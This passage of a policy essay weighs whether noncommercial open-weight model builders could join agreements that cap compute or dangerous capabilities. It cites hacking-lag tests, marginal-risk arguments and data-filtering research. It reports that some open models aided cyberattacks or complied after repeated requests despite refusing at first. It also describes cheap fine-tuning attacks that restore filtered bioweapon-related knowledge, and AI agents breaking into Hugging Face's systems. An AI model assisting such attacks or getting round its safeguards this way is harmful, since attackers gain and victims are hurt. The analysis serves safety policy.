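Outsiders have to reach only the ceiling, so they would catch up sooner if it were stricter. If the frontier were at 173 and the ceiling at 160, a builder at 150 would have to gain 10 points, which would take 9 months at the fast rate or 20 at the slow one. If the ceiling is below what outsiders have already built, the agreement fails at once unless it binds them too.

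MIRI's draft treaty is of this last kind. Scher and colleagues propose limits on training compute instead of benchmark scores, in a coalition led by the United States and China that aims to include every country:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Noncommercial models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Small research models |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Falcon 40B (0.24 × 10^24), BLOOM (0.37 × 10^24) |
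| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | OLMo 2 32B (1.3 × 10^24), K2 Horizon 375B (2.4 × 10^24), Falcon 180B (3.8 × 10^24), Apertus 70B (6.7 × 10^24) |

Noncommercial builders have been training models above the draft's limit since 2023. They could keep the models they have, because the draft restricts new training and preserves access to existing AI. But Ai2, IFM and the Swiss universities would have to stop training models as large as their current ones. Unlike the legislation Anthropic proposed in June 2026, the draft has no exemption for developers without revenue, and its limit is a tenth as high.

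Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. They point out that companies' models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are only slightly above it. Before their draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium that borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

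The draft would also require inspectors at any site with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university group that fine-tunes models on one eight-chip server could continue as before. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, while Ai2's cluster of 1,024 could finish one in a month. Because that cluster is over the 16-chip limit, Ai2 would have inspectors on site even if it trained only small models.

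Whether noncommercial builders have reason to sign or refuse depends on the kind of ceiling. A promise not to exceed today's best closed model would not restrict IFM for a year and a half or more, so its government could make that promise now with little sacrifice. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would end IFM's main programme as soon as it took effect. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the United States and China do, for reasons that include security, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

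A limit on compute alone would also become less effective over time. A model like K2 Horizon's flagship trained with 10^24 FLOP would score around 146, about 4 points below the flagship itself and 27 below the frontier of November 2026. If methods improved threefold a year, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, a builder's models would gain almost 5 points a year and reach that frontier in five to six years without exceeding the limit. At sixfold a year, it would take about three and a half years.

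Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better training methods too. They note that a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They intend the restrictions to be narrow and would allow AI for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Such a rule would limit only one of a company's several activities, but it would restrict Ai2's main work, which is discovering how to train general language models and publishing the method.

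## Can a model behind the frontier still defeat an agreement about dangerous capabilities?

A model behind the frontier can still defeat an agreement if it is the first model with published weights to cross the harm threshold. In most fields that would currently be a company's model, because companies publish the strongest weights. If companies agreed to stop publishing them, the first could well be a noncommercial model. In specialised fields such as biology, noncommercial builders may already be ahead.

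### The threshold doesn't move

An agreement about dangerous capabilities tries to keep a particular ability out of general reach. Its success depends on when a builder's model gets that ability, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Suppose a builder's best model scores 150 on the ECI and improves by 14 points a year, and models become dangerous in some way at 165. The builder will cross that threshold in about 13 months. If the leaders start at 173 and improve at the same pace, they will have reached 188 by then. The builder will still be 23 points behind, but its model will be dangerous. A real threshold would concern one skill rather than a general score, but the same reasoning applies.

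Nobody can recall published weights, so the agreement fails on the day of the first public release. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but they can use it only if they know that a closed model has crossed the threshold, and they benefit most if they have access to that model.

How long a lag needs to be depends on who has to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Six months might be enough for a software company to fix its worst bugs but not for a hospital to replace its old equipment.

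### How long is the lag for hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese companies' models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. The easiest tasks were suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest to experts with at least ten years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

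The second test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, a result that AISI's headline range leaves out.

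AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
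| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | More than 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is for the open-weight model that scored highest on its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model matched the closed frontier of January or February. That was before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI warns that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

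Other tests suggest that they hadn't done so by the summer. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

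The models' safeguards did little to make up for the control that developers lose by publishing weights. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after AISI asked again a few times. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn known flaws in widely used software into working attacks, so public weights are already useful to some attackers.

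Open models are also cheap to run. At list prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts make up for some of the difference in skill, but they don't help where the weaker model always gets stuck at the same step.

Lyptus Research's study measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a person would need to do them. The Decoder reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Open models trail closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one. At this pace, a builder 12 months behind would have a model that handles tasks less than a quarter as long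 as the leaders' models can, but it would still reach the leaders' current level in a year.

### From data centres to gaming computers

The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, and most users would have to rent one from a company that might notice what they were doing. Someone using a model that runs on a home computer avoids that risk.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on one top-end gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on the Artificial Analysis index, a ranking based on people's votes, and two tests of knowledge and reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular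 benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Small noncommercial models lag further, at least on the few scores that can be compared with Epoch's data:

- Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B scored 59% on GPQA Diamond in December 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60% 15 months earlier.
- IFM's 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon scored 82% on the same test in September 2026, in IFM's own run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84% 17 months earlier.
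- TII's Falcon 3 10B scored 44% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude 2, then 17 months old, had scored 49%.

None of these tests measures a dangerous ability. But they suggest that if small companies' models gained one within a year of frontier models, noncommercial builders would take perhaps half a year longer.

### How dangerous are noncommercial models?

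All the hacking results above are for companies' models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each might have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and K2 Horizon wouldn't have been a candidate. Its lag in hacking can only be inferred from other tests, such as command-line tasks, where it scored lower than GLM-5.2. If it is no better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, it trailed the closed models by at least seven to nine months when IFM released it.

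In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two of Ai2's small models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers ran two more tests. One left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other didn't show the options.

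| Model | Developer | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 72% | 65% | 46% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Ai2 | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Ai2 | 66% | 56% | 45% |

Ai2's models scored nearly as high as Meta's model of about the same size. A nonprofit's model can therefore pick up the kind of knowledge tested from ordinary training data without anyone intending it. The scores don't show that any of the three could help someone make a weapon, which would also require planning, practical laboratory skill and probably the ability to interpret images.

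### Does one more open model make a difference?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors proposed in 2024 judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. K2 Horizon adds very little risk by this standard, because someone planning a cyberattack could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which are stronger.

I think the objection holds for any threshold that public weights have already crossed. No agreement can undo those releases, and a ban on weaker models would have drawbacks without preventing much harm. Openness also helps defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

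Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep AI's offensive hacking abilities from malicious users. The tests by AISI and CAISI don't support this for the most advanced abilities, since the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a wide margin. Open-weight models haven't yet crossed some thresholds, and an agreement could still keep them from doing so.

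For those thresholds, the marginal risk of a noncommercial model depends on what companies do. Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold in month 0, the best open-weight company is six months behind, and the best noncommercial builder is twelve months behind:

| Who publishes weights above the threshold | First public weights | What the noncommercial release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and noncommercial builders | Month 6, from a company | Little, since it comes six months later |
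| Only noncommercial builders | Month 12, from a noncommercial builder | All of the risk from public weights |
| Neither | None from these developers | Nothing |

If only the companies agree to withhold their weights, defenders get six more months and then face the same problem. They might get somewhat longer, because noncommercial builders could no longer use the companies' new models to train their own. To keep the ability out of public weights permanently, the agreement has to include the noncommercial builders too.

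Companies sometimes hold back a model's weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported the delay in August 2026, and Epoch AI listed the model as open-weight by mid-October, so the delay lasted about two months at most. A longer one would need an agreement or a law. So far, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models.

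Marginal risk is also a poor guide when several developers use it at once. If Moonshot, Zhipu and IFM all have models above a threshold, each can say that its release adds no risk because the other two will publish anyway. All three then publish, even though each might have held back if the others had.

### When the noncommercial model is first

Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, is the clearest example of a specialised model whose strength an index of general capability wouldn't show. The nonprofit Arc Institute led its development, so an agreement limited to the companies with the best general scores wouldn't cover it.

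As a precaution, Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so it's hard to say how much of the filter's protection remained after fine-tuning.

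A noncommercial developer could also be the first to release a model with a dangerous capability because it was less careful. Several frontier companies say they remove harmful material from their training data, though O'Brien and colleagues found that none explains in detail what it removed or how well this worked. If the open-weight companies also removed such material and a university didn't, the university's weaker model might be the first public one with a particular piece of dangerous knowledge.

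### Can builders leave the danger out?

Noncommercial builders can reply that they don't have to choose between publishing a dangerous model and publishing nothing. The best evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford. EleutherAI, a noncommercial builder, has published the filtered models.

The filter works in three steps:

1. A language model lists key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats.
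2. A program searches each training document for the terms and keeps the roughly 92% of documents that have too few matches.
3. A small classifier, which learned partly from examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document that the search had flagged. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without filtering. With the guessable questions removed, the unfiltered model scored 44% on WMDP-Bio and a filtered one scored 34%. When the answer options were hidden, filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly, lowering the MMLU score from 45.7% to 44.7%.

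O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened the added safeguards, but it didn't affect the filtered models.

Attacking this protection takes little computing power. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. The training text is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing material about real weapons would probably require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore helps most against people who have neither money nor training in biology.

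It doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. The researchers partly fixed this with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They point out that a person who can find the right documents may not gain much from the model. That seems less reassuring for a stronger model, which could explain and combine the documents.

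Later studies mostly support filtering for language models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained models on a filtered corpus and, during training, repeatedly adjusted them to be worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Attackers then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. Both researchers are at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, but they tested the method only on models of about a billion parameters.

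The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that attackers may be able to recover filtered abilities by fine-tuning the model or reading them out of its internal states. This matters because biology is the field where a noncommercial builder is most likely to be first.

Cost wouldn't stop a builder like IFM from filtering its training text. O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $6,000 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. If the cost rises in proportion to the amount of text, filtering the 17 trillion tokens used for K2 Horizon's flagship would cost about $180,000, compared with about $3 million for the training run. Filtering might not work as well on the flagship, though, because the test models used about a hundredth of its compute,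 and a stronger model might infer some of the removed information.

Full openness makes filtering harder. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but held back the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. A fully open developer that published its filter and its unfiltered sources would show everyone which documents it considered dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a different method, which confines the dangerous knowledge to certain parameters that the developer can delete after training. A developer that used this method would have to withhold the checkpoints from before the deletion, which the strict standard for fully open models requires it to publish.

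Builders that start from a company's weights, as Ai2 did with Tülu 3, can't filter the pre-training data. Those that train on text from other models would have to filter that text too. Apertus's filter for toxic text probably doesn't help either, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic material gave little protection against fine-tuning and made models easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not a general willingness to comply.

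By the same reasoning, filtering would do little to limit a model's hacking ability, which depends on programming and planning skills that every builder wants its model to have. A noncommercial builder could offer filtering as its part of an agreement on biological weapons, but an agreement on cyberattacks would require it to test each model before release and withhold the weights of any that crossed the threshold.
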